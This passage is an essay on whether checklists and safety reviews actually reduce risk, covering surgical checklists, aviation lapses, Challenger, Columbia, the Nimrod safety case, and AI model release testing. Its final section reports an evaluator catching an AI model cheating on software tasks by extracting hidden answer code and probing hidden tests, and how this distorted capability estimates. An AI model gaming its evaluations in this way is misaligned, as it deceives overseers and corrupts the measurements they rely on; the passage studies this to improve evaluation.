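In Norway, the random order gives some protection against background trends, but there were only five groups to put in order. Two of the checklist's critics, David Urbach and Justin Dimick, debated the evidence with two of its developers in the 2019 paper *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* The critics pointed out that the Norwegian researchers had left out operations on which teams did not comply with the list. This is only partly fair, because the analysis that adjusted for differences between patients excluded those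 operations, but the 12.4 percent complication rate in the table includes them. The rate was 11.5 percent when teams used all three parts of the list.

The two percentages also imply that complications occurred in about 15 percent of the 820 operations in which teams used only part of the list or none of it. That is well below the 19.9 percent recorded before teams had the list. Perhaps its introduction made teams more careful even when they did not complete it. Complications may already have been falling, or the mix of patients may have changed. Orthopaedic operations made up a third of the total before the list was introduced and more than half of those in which teams later used it fully.

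*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found mixed results at other hospitals. In one American study of 6,935 patients, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent, but infections across all types of surgery fell only from 3.13 to 2.96 percent. A hospital could make its results look better by reporting only the colorectal figures.

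A similar problem arises with whole hospitals. Of 101 hospitals in Ontario, six had significantly fewer complications after introducing a checklist and three had significantly more. Even if the checklists had no effect, about five hospitals would have shown a significant change in one direction or the other by chance, at the usual threshold. Each of the six that improved could have published an encouraging study, while the other 95 would have had less reason to publish.

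### What staff record and what they do

Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist for at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010. The patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures in an editorial on the Ontario study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. If he was right, the Ontario study measured the effect of hospitals reporting that they used a checklist, which may differ considerably from the effect of using one.

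Studies of operations give good reason to doubt that a completed checklist means the checks were done properly. In *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Shauna Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations at a children's hospital that had recorded full compliance with the part of the list used before the incision. No team carried out every item, and on average teams did fewer than half. Stephanie Russ and colleagues observed teams in English hospitals for a study published in 2015. At the check before the incision, someone who should have taken part was absent more than 40 percent of the time, and the team did not properly pause to concentrate on the check more than 70 percent of the time.

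Comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with patients whose teams did not might show the benefit of real use. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist for only 39 percent of operations. Compared with patients treated before the hospital introduced it, patients had 0.23 times the odds of dying when teams fully completed it, 1.16 times the odds when teams completed only part of it, and 1.57 times the odds when teams completed none of it.

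A useless checklist could produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence for careful use than it looks. Suppose a checklist has no effect at a hospital that performs 900 planned operations, of which 1 percent end in death, and 100 emergency operations, of which 11 percent do. Staff complete the list for 500 of the planned operations but have no time to complete it for the emergencies. Five of the 500 patients with a completed list die, or 1 percent. Among the other 500, four planned patients and 11 emergency patients die, or 3 percent. Patients with a completed list die a third as often because none of them had emergency surgery. Urbach and colleagues thought such differences between patients probably explained much of the Dutch result.

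### Whether the steps explain the improvement

If the steps did the work, hospitals that improved most at carrying them out should have had the largest falls in complications. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the steps, including timely antibiotics, a spoken check of the patient's identity and a count of the sponges used in the operation. They published the share of patients who received all six at each hospital, which allows a rough test:

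| Site | Patients who received all six steps | Patients with complications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

The two sites where this measure rose most, 2 and 8, had fairly small falls in complications. At site 1, staff already did nearly everything and did no more afterwards, yet complications fell by 4.6 percentage points. This suggests something other than the six steps helped, possibly the briefings and introductions. The researchers could not measure how often teams carried those out.

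The results at Site 5 support the opposite conclusion. No patient there received all six steps in either period, because staff almost never assessed patients' airways in the way the study required. But the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent, about as much as complications fell overall. Giving antibiotics on time takes very little thought, and that step alone may account for most of the improvement.

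Each site had a few hundred patients per period, so chance could account for some of these differences. The Norwegian researchers later studied one of their two hospitals more closely. In *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality*, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) report that when teams used the whole list, the share of patients who received antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5 to 63.1 percent, and the use of warming blankets from 35.3 to 42.4 percent. Surgical infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 percent.

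Those changes in care look too small to explain such a large fall. The researchers estimated that the odds of infection were 0.54 times as high with antibiotics before the incision and 0.24 times as high with a warming blanket. If the two steps caused these differences and acted independently, giving them to a few more patients should have cut infections by about 12 percent, but infections fell by 51 percent. Other steps, better teamwork, or the background trends that complicate all these studies could account for some of the difference.

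The evidence on teamwork is inconsistent. In the 2019 debate, Alex Haynes and Gawande cited a voluntary programme in South Carolina that gave hospitals coaching and team training along with the checklist. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22 percent in the hospitals that completed the programme and did not fall in the others, and deaths fell more where staff reported larger improvements in communication and coordination. But hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better run to begin with. Haugen and colleagues surveyed staff during their own trial and didn't find the improvement in safety culture they had expected, though complications fell sharply.

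### The Michigan intensive-care project

Much of the enthusiasm for medical checklists began with a project led by Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University. The project covered more than 100 intensive-care units, nearly all in Michigan, and aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines by making sure staff followed five precautions, such as cleaning the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine. Pronovost and colleagues published the results in 2006. According to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of central-line use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

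Besides introducing the checklist, the project put the necessary supplies together on a cart, gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a precaution, and regularly told each unit its infection rate. Newspapers often credited the checklist. In *Reality Check for Checklists* (2009), the sociologist Charles Bosk and colleagues argued that this popular account had mistaken a social problem for a technical one. Everyone knew that doctors should wash their hands, but it was hard to create a hospital where a nurse could tell a senior doctor to start again and expect support. Pronovost co-authored the paper, so he clearly didn't think the checklist alone was responsible for the project's results.

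Mary Dixon-Woods, Bosk, Pronovost and two colleagues developed the argument in *Explaining Michigan* (2011). They thought that units joined and stayed partly because others had, that a network of peers persuaded staff to see infections as their own responsibility instead of an unavoidable result of treatment, and that the infection figures put pressure on units that lagged behind. This is plausible, but they worked it out after the results were known, and no units had received the checklist without the rest of the programme. England later ran a similar programme called Matching Michigan. Infections fell there too, but they were also falling in units that had not yet started the programme, so some of Michigan's improvement may have come from a wider trend.

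Even if Bosk and colleagues are right, they have explained only why staff took the precautions. Chlorhexidine kills bacteria whether or not the doctor believes in the project. The Michigan evidence is therefore compatible with the view that the steps themselves prevent infections, as long as something makes people carry them out.

### Skipped checks in the cockpit

Airline pilots have used checklists for much longer than surgeons, and their profession takes them very seriously. In 2010 Key Dismukes and Ben Berman published *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, a NASA study in which observers rode on 60 airline flights and recorded 899 departures from procedure. Of these, 194 involved checklists, which is about three per flight. Many were lapses that Degani and Wiener had described 20 years earlier, such as answering a checklist item without looking. Some crews also used a checklist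 to prompt each action when it was meant to confirm actions they had already taken, and so lost the second check. Dismukes and Berman mostly blamed interruptions, time pressure and the way people stop noticing what they have done thousands of times.

None of those flights crashed, and nearly all such lapses did no harm. But the accident at Bedford, Massachusetts, on May 31, 2014, shows that they can continue for a long time before one is fatal. A Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway, killing all seven people on board, because its crew had tried to take off with the controls locked, as the crew of Boeing's Model 299 had in 1935.

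The crew should have moved the controls through their full range before takeoff, which would have revealed at once that they were locked. According to NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), the aircraft's data recorder showed that they had failed to do this check completely before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs. Those omissions had caused no harm because the lock was off on those flights. The cockpit recording of the last flight contained no discussion of checklists. When the captain discovered that the controls were locked, the crew had about 11 seconds to begin braking and still stop on the pavement, and they used nearly all of it before they applied the brakes. They reduced power about four seconds after that.

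The aircraft had a second defence that didn't depend on anyone's attention. With the lock on, a mechanical link was supposed to keep the throttles from moving more than 6 degrees, too little for the jet to gather much speed. In tests on nine other aircraft of the same type, the throttles could move three to four times that far. Gulfstream had used a review of engineering drawings to show that the link met the regulations, and nobody had tested whether it worked.

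The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out how common such omissions were. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) used recorder data from 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015. Unlike the completed form in an Ontario hospital, this data shows what people did. Crews made only a partial check before 15.62 percent of the flights and none before 2.03 percent.

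Some of the partial checks would probably have revealed a lock, because NBAA counted a check as partial if even one control surface fell short of full travel. But only about 1 percent of business aircraft operators monitored their flight data in this way, and they may well be the more careful ones.

After the accident, the share of flights with no check at all fell from 2.80 percent to an average of 1.47 percent, but it was back to about 2 percent by the end of 2015. Total noncompliance hardly changed. NBAA blamed complacency and poor discipline. In a safety alert, the NTSB called the Bedford crew's omissions intentional, but noted that people often skip steps because of interruptions, distractions and time pressure as well as complacency. If habit and interruption are the main causes, telling pilots to be more disciplined will probably have little lasting effect.

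### "It works if properly used"

Defenders of the surgical checklist usually reply to the Ontario results that hospitals didn't use it properly. In an objection carried by Longwoods, a health-care publisher, people who had helped introduce the list across Canada worried that the study might lead hospitals to neglect it. In the 2019 debate, Haynes and Gawande noted that the English health service had required the list without giving hospitals enough support, so hospitals kept excellent records but used the list inconsistently. They contrasted this with Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39 percent during a national safety programme that emphasized the list. Deaths among patients who had no operation did not show the same fall.

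When a checklist fails, the reason may well be that staff didn't use it properly, just as a drug doesn't work if patients don't take it. But if proper use is judged by the results, so that every failure is blamed on staff using the checklist badly, no result could ever count against it.

Ontario already provides some evidence against the simplest version of the defence. Of its 101 hospitals, 97 had run an educational programme or made some other special effort when they introduced the list, so most staff got more than a new form. Urbach and colleagues also guessed that hospitals adopting a checklist early were keener on it, but these did no better than the rest. Defenders can reasonably reply that a short course isn't team training and that early adoption is a poor measure of enthusiasm, but these replies make it more important to say in advance how much training is enough.

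To make the claim refutable, its defenders would have to define proper use before seeing any results. They might require the whole team to be present, everyone to stop other work, and someone to say each item aloud and wait for an answer. Observers who don't know what happened to the patients would then score a sample of operations against that definition.

Researchers would also have to separate the checklist's effect from that of the accompanying training, since Haynes and Gawande accept that a hospital good at adopting checklists may simply be good at improving. They could randomly assign hospitals to get the checklist, team training, both or neither, and compare outcomes for all patients, including those whose teams skipped the checklist. If the checklist alone reduced complications, that would favour the view that the steps matter most. If training alone worked as well as both, the checklist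 would add little. If hospitals with both met the agreed standard of use but did no better than hospitals with neither, defenders would have to accept that the checklist doesn't work even when used properly. The trial would need to be very large, since even Ontario's hospitals were too few to detect a small change in deaths.

A government deciding whether to make a checklist compulsory has a further reason to doubt the defence. It can require hospitals to report that they use the list, but it can't ensure that staff take it seriously. Even if proper use saves many lives, the government needs to know what a requirement achieves in ordinary hospitals with ordinary training and supervision. The results from Ontario are more relevant to that question than those from eight hospitals that chose to join a study.

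### Which items work by rote

No one has run a trial comparing different kinds of checklist item, but the evidence suggests that some depend on attention much more than others. Items such as antibiotics, skin antiseptic and perhaps warming blankets are the safest to complete mechanically, because the action itself protects the patient. Staff still have to carry them out, which is why the Michigan project gave nurses the power to intervene.

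Some checks also work by rote because anyone who does them will notice a fault. A pilot who pushes the control column to its stops out of habit will notice if it doesn't move. The Bedford crew had stopped doing this check, and doing it even absent-mindedly would very likely have saved them. By contrast, a pilot who answers "set" without looking learns nothing about the flaps. An airline can make that item harder to complete mindlessly by requiring the pilot to read out the actual setting from the gauge, though a pilot who expects a certain number may still see it when the gauge shows another.

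Items that require someone to share their thoughts are the most likely to fail when people only complete them. On the surgical checklist, one such item is the question of what could go wrong in this operation. A surgeon who answers "nothing special" every time completes the item but tells the team nothing. Yet only this kind of item can bring up a danger that the list's writers didn't foresee.

The six-item release checklist also mixes items that can be completed mechanically with items that can't. Software can compare a score with a threshold and reject results from any version of the model except the one the developer plans to release. Neither check needs anyone's full attention once it is set up. But nobody can list the hazards of a new model by rote, as the hasty team tried to do.

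## Whether a completed review can hide a danger

A review that staff complete mechanically may waste their time and also make them less alert to danger. People who believe that a review has dealt with a danger have less reason to watch for it and less patience with a colleague who still worries about it. If the review had no real chance of finding the danger, the organization becomes more confident without knowing any more about it.

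In February 2009 the Australian government announced that it would pay for insulation in private homes. That month, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving a type of foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops, hired consultants, and produced a risk register that left out training, competence and workplace safety. By February 2010 four young installers had died, all of whom had lacked training and supervision. Two died from electric shocks after using metal staples with the foil. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, conclude that the risk assessment effectively destroyed the officials' initial awareness of the danger.

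### Probative blindness

Andrew Rae, John McDermid and Rob Alexander, who study the safety of engineered systems, introduced the term "probative blindness" in 2014. In a later paper, Rae and Alexander define it as a property of safety activities that give people more confidence than is justified by what the activities reveal about real problems. The term applies to a particular activity on a particular occasion, so a good technique can be probatively blind if it is used too late or by the wrong people.

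Many reviews are meant both to find out whether a system is safe and to convince others that it is. Regulators typically assume that a review which demonstrates safety would have revealed danger if there were any, and probative blindness occurs when that assumption is false.

Rae and Alexander distinguish a completed review that hides a danger from other failures that look similar after an accident. Sometimes nobody did the review, or the review worked and managers understood the danger but were unable or unwilling to act.

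The two researchers searched accident records for activities that people expected to provide information about safety but that didn't change decision makers' beliefs. Taken literally, that criterion is too broad, because it would count the confident captain's look at the flaps as blind even though she would have noticed if they were wrong. The criterion should be whether people would have changed their minds if the danger had been there.

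### The same pass from three tests

Item 3 on the six-item release checklist, that the results fall below the threshold, shows why this matters. If the team again starts from a 10 percent chance of danger, what it learns from a pass depends on how it tests:

| How the team tests | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test | 10% | 95% | 1.2% |
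| Weak test | 80% | 95% | 8.6% |
| Any test, with every failure explained away | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The same calculation gives 0.080 divided by 0.935, or about 8.6 percent, for the weak test. If the team explains away every failure, every model passes and gets the same tick on the form, but the team learns nothing from the result.

The harm comes when a team believes it has run the strong test but has explained everything away. It will estimate the risk at 1.2 percent when its estimate should still be 10 percent, and it may choose safeguards based on the lower figure.

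Explaining away a failure is sometimes reasonable. Of 1,000 models tested under these assumptions, the strong test would fail 90 dangerous ones and 45 harmless ones, so a third of the failures would be false alarms. If only 1 percent of models were dangerous, it would fail 9 dangerous ones and about 50 harmless ones, so roughly 85 percent of the failures would be false alarms. A team that starts out very confident that its model is safe therefore has good reason, given that belief, to suspect the test, but it ran the test partly to check whether that confidence was justified.

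### Reviews that rest on other reviews

More reviews don't necessarily help. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries on two Boeing 787s failed within ten days of each other, one of them in flight. In both batteries, a short circuit in one cell had spread to neighbouring cells. The battery's maker, GS Yuasa, had ruled this out on the basis of a single documented test, in which it drove a nail through a cell. It ran the test on a development version of the battery and below the battery's maximum operating temperature.

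Thales, which designed the subsystem containing the batteries, used the maker's figures in its own risk analysis. Boeing relied on Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's work. Rae and Alexander call the result an inverted pyramid, because each organization's approval made the evidence seem stronger while all of it rested on the same few tests.

In the release example, if a model passed three independent reviews, each as good as the strong test, the chance of danger would fall to about 1 in 7,700. But if the second and third reviewers only repeated the first reviewer's conclusion, the chance would still be about 1 in 90. An officer who saw three signatures would have to find out what each reviewer had examined before she could tell which figure was closer to the truth.

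The same concern applies to panels of experts. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that using experts, combining several opinions and collecting them by a formal method each increase people's confidence in a safety analysis. That confidence doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for debris and for wrinkles in the cell windings, and rejected fewer than 1 percent. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect. Defective batteries would have passed even if a technician had followed the instructions perfectly and examined every image carefully.

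### When testers blame the test

On April 20, 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico tested whether cement had sealed the bottom of a well. They reduced the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it stayed low. If it rose, oil or gas was probably entering the well.

The pressure in the drill pipe rose in each of three attempts at the test. The crew decided that fluid around the pipe was squeezing it, which they called a "bladder effect". They then measured the pressure in a smaller pipe, where it stayed low, and counted this as a pass although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out that day, and 11 people died. Laboratory tests had also found the cement mixture unstable three times, and each time people had blamed the test conditions. Nobody had the results of the fourth test until the cement was already in the well.

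The crew seem to have believed their explanation, so this differs from sham reasoning. They thought the check was routine and expected it to succeed. A different explanation would have contradicted much of what they believed about the well.

Repeating a test until the model passes weakens the test, even if nobody changes how it works. If a team allows up to three tries at the strong test and accepts any pass, a dangerous model has about a 27 percent chance of getting through, assuming the tries are independent. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2.9 percent, instead of the 1.2 percent from a single try. If the team sets no limit and keeps testing until the model passes, it learns nothing from the pass.

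A team shouldn't have to accept a result from broken equipment, but it can decide in advance what would justify repeating a test, just as it does with the threshold. It should apply the same standard to passes as to failures. People tend to examine evidence less critically when it supports the conclusion they prefer, so a team that investigates every failure but no passes will correct false failures and leave false passes in place.

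### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets had let hot gas leak through. NASA had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged the rings.

Before every launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review. The contractor's engineers reported any problems, and officials at each higher level questioned them and decided whether the shuttle could fly. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and interviewed participants for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, although she had suspected them of breaking the rules to keep to the schedule.

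Vaughan described a sequence that happened repeatedly. Engineers found unexpected damage to a ring, formally reported it, and analysed it. They concluded that the joint would still work, partly because there was a second ring behind the first. Officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, engineers came to expect such damage, so it took something worse to alarm them the next time. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

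Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before, although the designers had never intended hot gas to damage the rings. If each review accepted damage up to 20 percent worse than the worst so far (an invented figure), then after ten reviews officials could be accepting more than six times as much damage as they started with, without having made a large concession at any one meeting. Someone would have to compare the latest damage with the original design to notice the change.

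Rae and Alexander, citing Vaughan's later work, say that NASA readily put a great deal of effort into managing safety issues but was very reluctant to believe it had real safety problems.

The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The engineers hadn't compared the temperatures of all the flights, with and without ring damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident made that comparison and found signs of heat damage after every launch below 61 degrees Fahrenheit but after only 4 of the 21 warmer ones.

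Defenders of fixed procedures can fairly cite this, since one more checklist item, requiring engineers to include the undamaged flights, might have changed the decision. But Vaughan also found that NASA's strict standards for technical arguments put the engineers at a disadvantage. They were worried about the cold but couldn't quantify the danger, so reviewers who gave weight only to numbers largely discounted their worry.

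### Columbia

NASA changed its procedures after Challenger, but the pattern returned. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its crew of seven. It broke up because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch. The original design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding any debris, but it had shed debris since the first flight.

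After one early mission, NASA classified a foam strike as an anomaly, which meant someone had to prove it did not threaten safety. According to Rae and Alexander, the next review discussed how to repair the damage and closed the matter without considering the future risk. After a later flight with a larger area of damaged tiles than any before it, NASA recorded the danger as an "accepted risk".

In a review shortly before Columbia's last flight, a report estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the part of the tank in question. The analysts had left out several known losses and assumed that no foam came off on flights with no record of a loss. Accident investigators later estimated the chance of foam coming off at about 10 percent. The flawed report still gave officials an accepted reason to treat the next foam strike as harmless.

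While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which indicated that the damage was dangerous. They believed the model tended to exaggerate, so they judged the damage acceptable. They were far from certain, but less of their doubt came through as the results passed up to the managers. The managers also expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. This reversed the burden of proof, so missing evidence counted in favour of landing as planned.

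The earlier strikes could reasonably have been seen as a warning or as reassurance. Sandman (2015) writes in *Warning, or False Alarm* that safety professionals tend to see a near miss as a warning, whereas almost everyone else sees it as a sign that the risk is low. A harmless strike is some evidence that strikes are usually harmless. But even the 111 safe flights NASA had completed by then are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of disaster as high as 2.7 percent per flight.

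Columbia may not be a pure case of probative blindness. Rae and Alexander concede that some of the accident board's language suggests managers knowingly accepted a risk they shouldn't have. They reject that reading because they found no direct evidence for it, but written records can seldom prove what a manager privately believed.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and collected near a pipe carrying very hot air. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, from Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, states that quite possibly no part of the aircraft had failed. The danger was in the design, and a careful study might have found it.

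The Ministry of Defence had commissioned such a study of the aircraft. This safety case took nearly four years, from 2001 to 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

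The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and H73, the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, was in both.

At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customers the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully and signed them off. QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them.

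Parts of the safety case were also false. It listed a system for detecting and putting out fires in the area where the fire started, but there was none. It described the hot pipe as in use only while the engines were starting, although crews routinely used it throughout a flight. Anyone who had flown the aircraft could have corrected the second mistake, but crews at the Nimrod's base didn't know the safety case existed.

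Haddon-Cave thought the deeper problem was that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw the safety case as a way of documenting what they already knew. Haddon-Cave (2017) later said that this kind of work had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that safety cases for AI could lead to the same problem.

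The Nimrod case is weaker evidence against fixed procedures than it first appears, because many people failed to follow them. The ministry's team ignored its own safety plan, and the adviser approved reports it had not opened. If the sign-off form had required that every hazard be closed and classified, a clerk with no knowledge of aircraft could have stopped the approval in 2004.

That rule would not have been enough. The ministry's team later went through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable". This would have satisfied the rule, but Haddon-Cave considered the rating plainly wrong. A mechanical check can confirm that every hazard has a rating, but someone who understands the aircraft and is willing to find a problem has to decide whether the rating is right.

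It is also hard to say how much the safety case contributed to the accident. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the full review, describes years of reorganization and a demand that the part of the ministry supporting the aircraft save 20 percent. The officers responsible for the Nimrod were preoccupied with these demands and paid too little attention to its safety. They might have neglected the danger even without a safety case.

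Still, the safety case probably made the danger harder to see. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the false claim about fire protection could have discouraged people from thinking further about fire. An engineer who believed that a system would detect and put out a fire had less reason to ask what might start one.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would look for what could go wrong. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). Rae and Alexander thought he had overlooked the confusion a new name would cause, but agreed that people do an activity differently if its stated purpose is to find danger.

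### Auditing the paperwork

An organization that worries about poor reviews may pay auditors to check them. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often reassure people without giving them much knowledge. Auditors cannot inspect everything an organization does, so they tend to examine its systems for controlling its work. The organization responds by producing the records that auditors need. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because, when a scandal or an accident shows that an audit missed something important, people usually demand more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing works.

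Haddon-Cave similarly found that auditors usually looked at how people had produced a safety case and paid little attention to whether it was right. According to the Military Aviation Authority, he cited a former railway inspector who had told another inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined the corrections that safety audits led to. Most dealt with paperwork, such as missing or outdated documents, and few with dangers in the work itself. If that is typical, an organization could act on every finding and still leave its workers about as exposed to harm as before.

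That study looked at the changes auditors asked organizations to make and did not measure how safe the organizations were. Some paperwork matters a great deal, such as a record of which version of a model a team tested. Supervisors may also fix a loose guardrail the day they see it, leaving only slower administrative problems for auditors to list. Power's argument was broader and drew more on finance and public services than on industrial safety.

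Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, cites a study of Finnish industry between 1977 and 1991 which found that fewer reported incidents in construction went with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82). Dekker suggests that low numbers may come from workplaces where managers don't want to hear bad news, though the correlation can't prove this because other differences could explain it. If he is right, an auditor who treated a low number as a sign of safety would be most reassured by the most dangerous sites. Dekker accepts that regulation and standard procedures made work much safer during the twentieth century, and objects mainly to adding more of them now.

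### Accidents as evidence

All four of Rae and Alexander's cases, like Challenger and the Nimrod, come from investigations of things that went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how well reviews usually work. Suppose developers apply the strong test to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test stops 90 of these, and the other 10 all cause accidents. Investigators who study the accidents will find that the test passed a dangerous model every time, even though it caught 90 of the 100 dangerous models.

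The 90 successes would leave little evidence to study. When an engineer finds a weak part, a colleague redesigns it, and the aircraft flies without incident, nobody investigates why. Case studies can therefore show that completed reviews sometimes give false confidence, and how this happens, but not how often.

Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter. In 1998, a team that reviewed the Nimrod fleet warned that falling resources and growing demands could threaten safety. Someone at the time dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The dismissal looks shameful after the accident, and Haddon-Cave was right that officials should have taken the warning more seriously. But the warning didn't identify the hot pipe or the fuel overflow, and many organizations that cut costs receive similar warnings and have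 no such accident.

Vaughan made the same point about Challenger. She thought the signs of danger had seemed weak, mixed or routine when engineers first saw them, and became obvious only after the accident. Rae and Alexander try to allow for hindsight by assuming that people acted reasonably given what they believed. But they take the accident reports' claims about causes at face value, so any hindsight in those reports carries over into their own conclusions.

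These objections make it unwise to say that most safety reviews miss dangers, but they don't help an organization judge its own reviews. To find out, researchers would have to study reviews that didn't precede accidents. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020), Rae, Provan and colleagues want their field to study mainly everyday work instead of accidents. Rae and Alexander had earlier suggested asking how often safety activities lead to significant changes in a design or in the way people operate it.

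A developer could start by counting its failed tests. The strong test wrongly fails 5 percent of harmless models, so among 60 harmless models it should produce about three false alarms. The chance of none is only about 5 percent. If 60 models in a row pass, the developer may have been lucky, but more likely the test is more lenient than its stated error rate implies, or people have been explaining failures away. A record with no false alarms should therefore worry the developer, even if every model it released was harmless.

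The count could also understate a review's value. Engineers who know a demanding review is coming may fix problems before it starts, so a review that rarely stops anything can still be the reason a product is safe. The developer should therefore also ask what its staff changed while preparing for the review. If they changed only the documents, the review is probably doing little to make the model safer.

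## Whether an AI evaluation protocol followed exactly still measures risk

A developer that counts its failed tests has to be able to tell when a model has failed one. METR (2026) had trouble with this in June, when it caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on a set of software tasks. METR's estimate of the model's ability from the same data was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating attempts.

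An AI evaluation protocol has to be written before the model exists, so that models can be compared fairly and testers can't choose whatever tests suit them. But this means the protocol relies on assumptions about how models will behave, and a new model can make one of them false even when testers can still follow every step.

### What the hours mean

The figure is a 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a person would need for tasks the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it does not measure how long the model runs. METR fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

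METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

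An invented example shows how much the count can matter. A model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths, and the last three columns give its success rate under each way of counting:

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
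| 16 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10% | 20% | 60% |

If testers count cheating as failure, the model's success rate falls to 50 percent on tasks of about 8 hours. If they discard the cheating attempts, it falls to 50 percent at 16 hours. If they count cheating as success, the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, so any figure for the 50 percent point would be a guess.

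METR's real results followed the same pattern. Its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours. But this left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

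### Why the rule did not settle the count

A tester who applied METR's standard rule mechanically would have reported only 11.3 hours. METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale you would stop trusting because it shows 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots.

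Each way of counting the attempts in which a model cheated depends on a guess about something nobody observed. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may have found the shortcut easier. Discarding them assumes that those tasks were no harder for the model than the others. Counting them as successes assumes that finding a loophole is as good as doing the work. That might be reasonable if the worry is hacking, but a model that fakes its results can't do useful research. When a model rarely cheats, these guesses make little difference, so the testers don't need to think about them.

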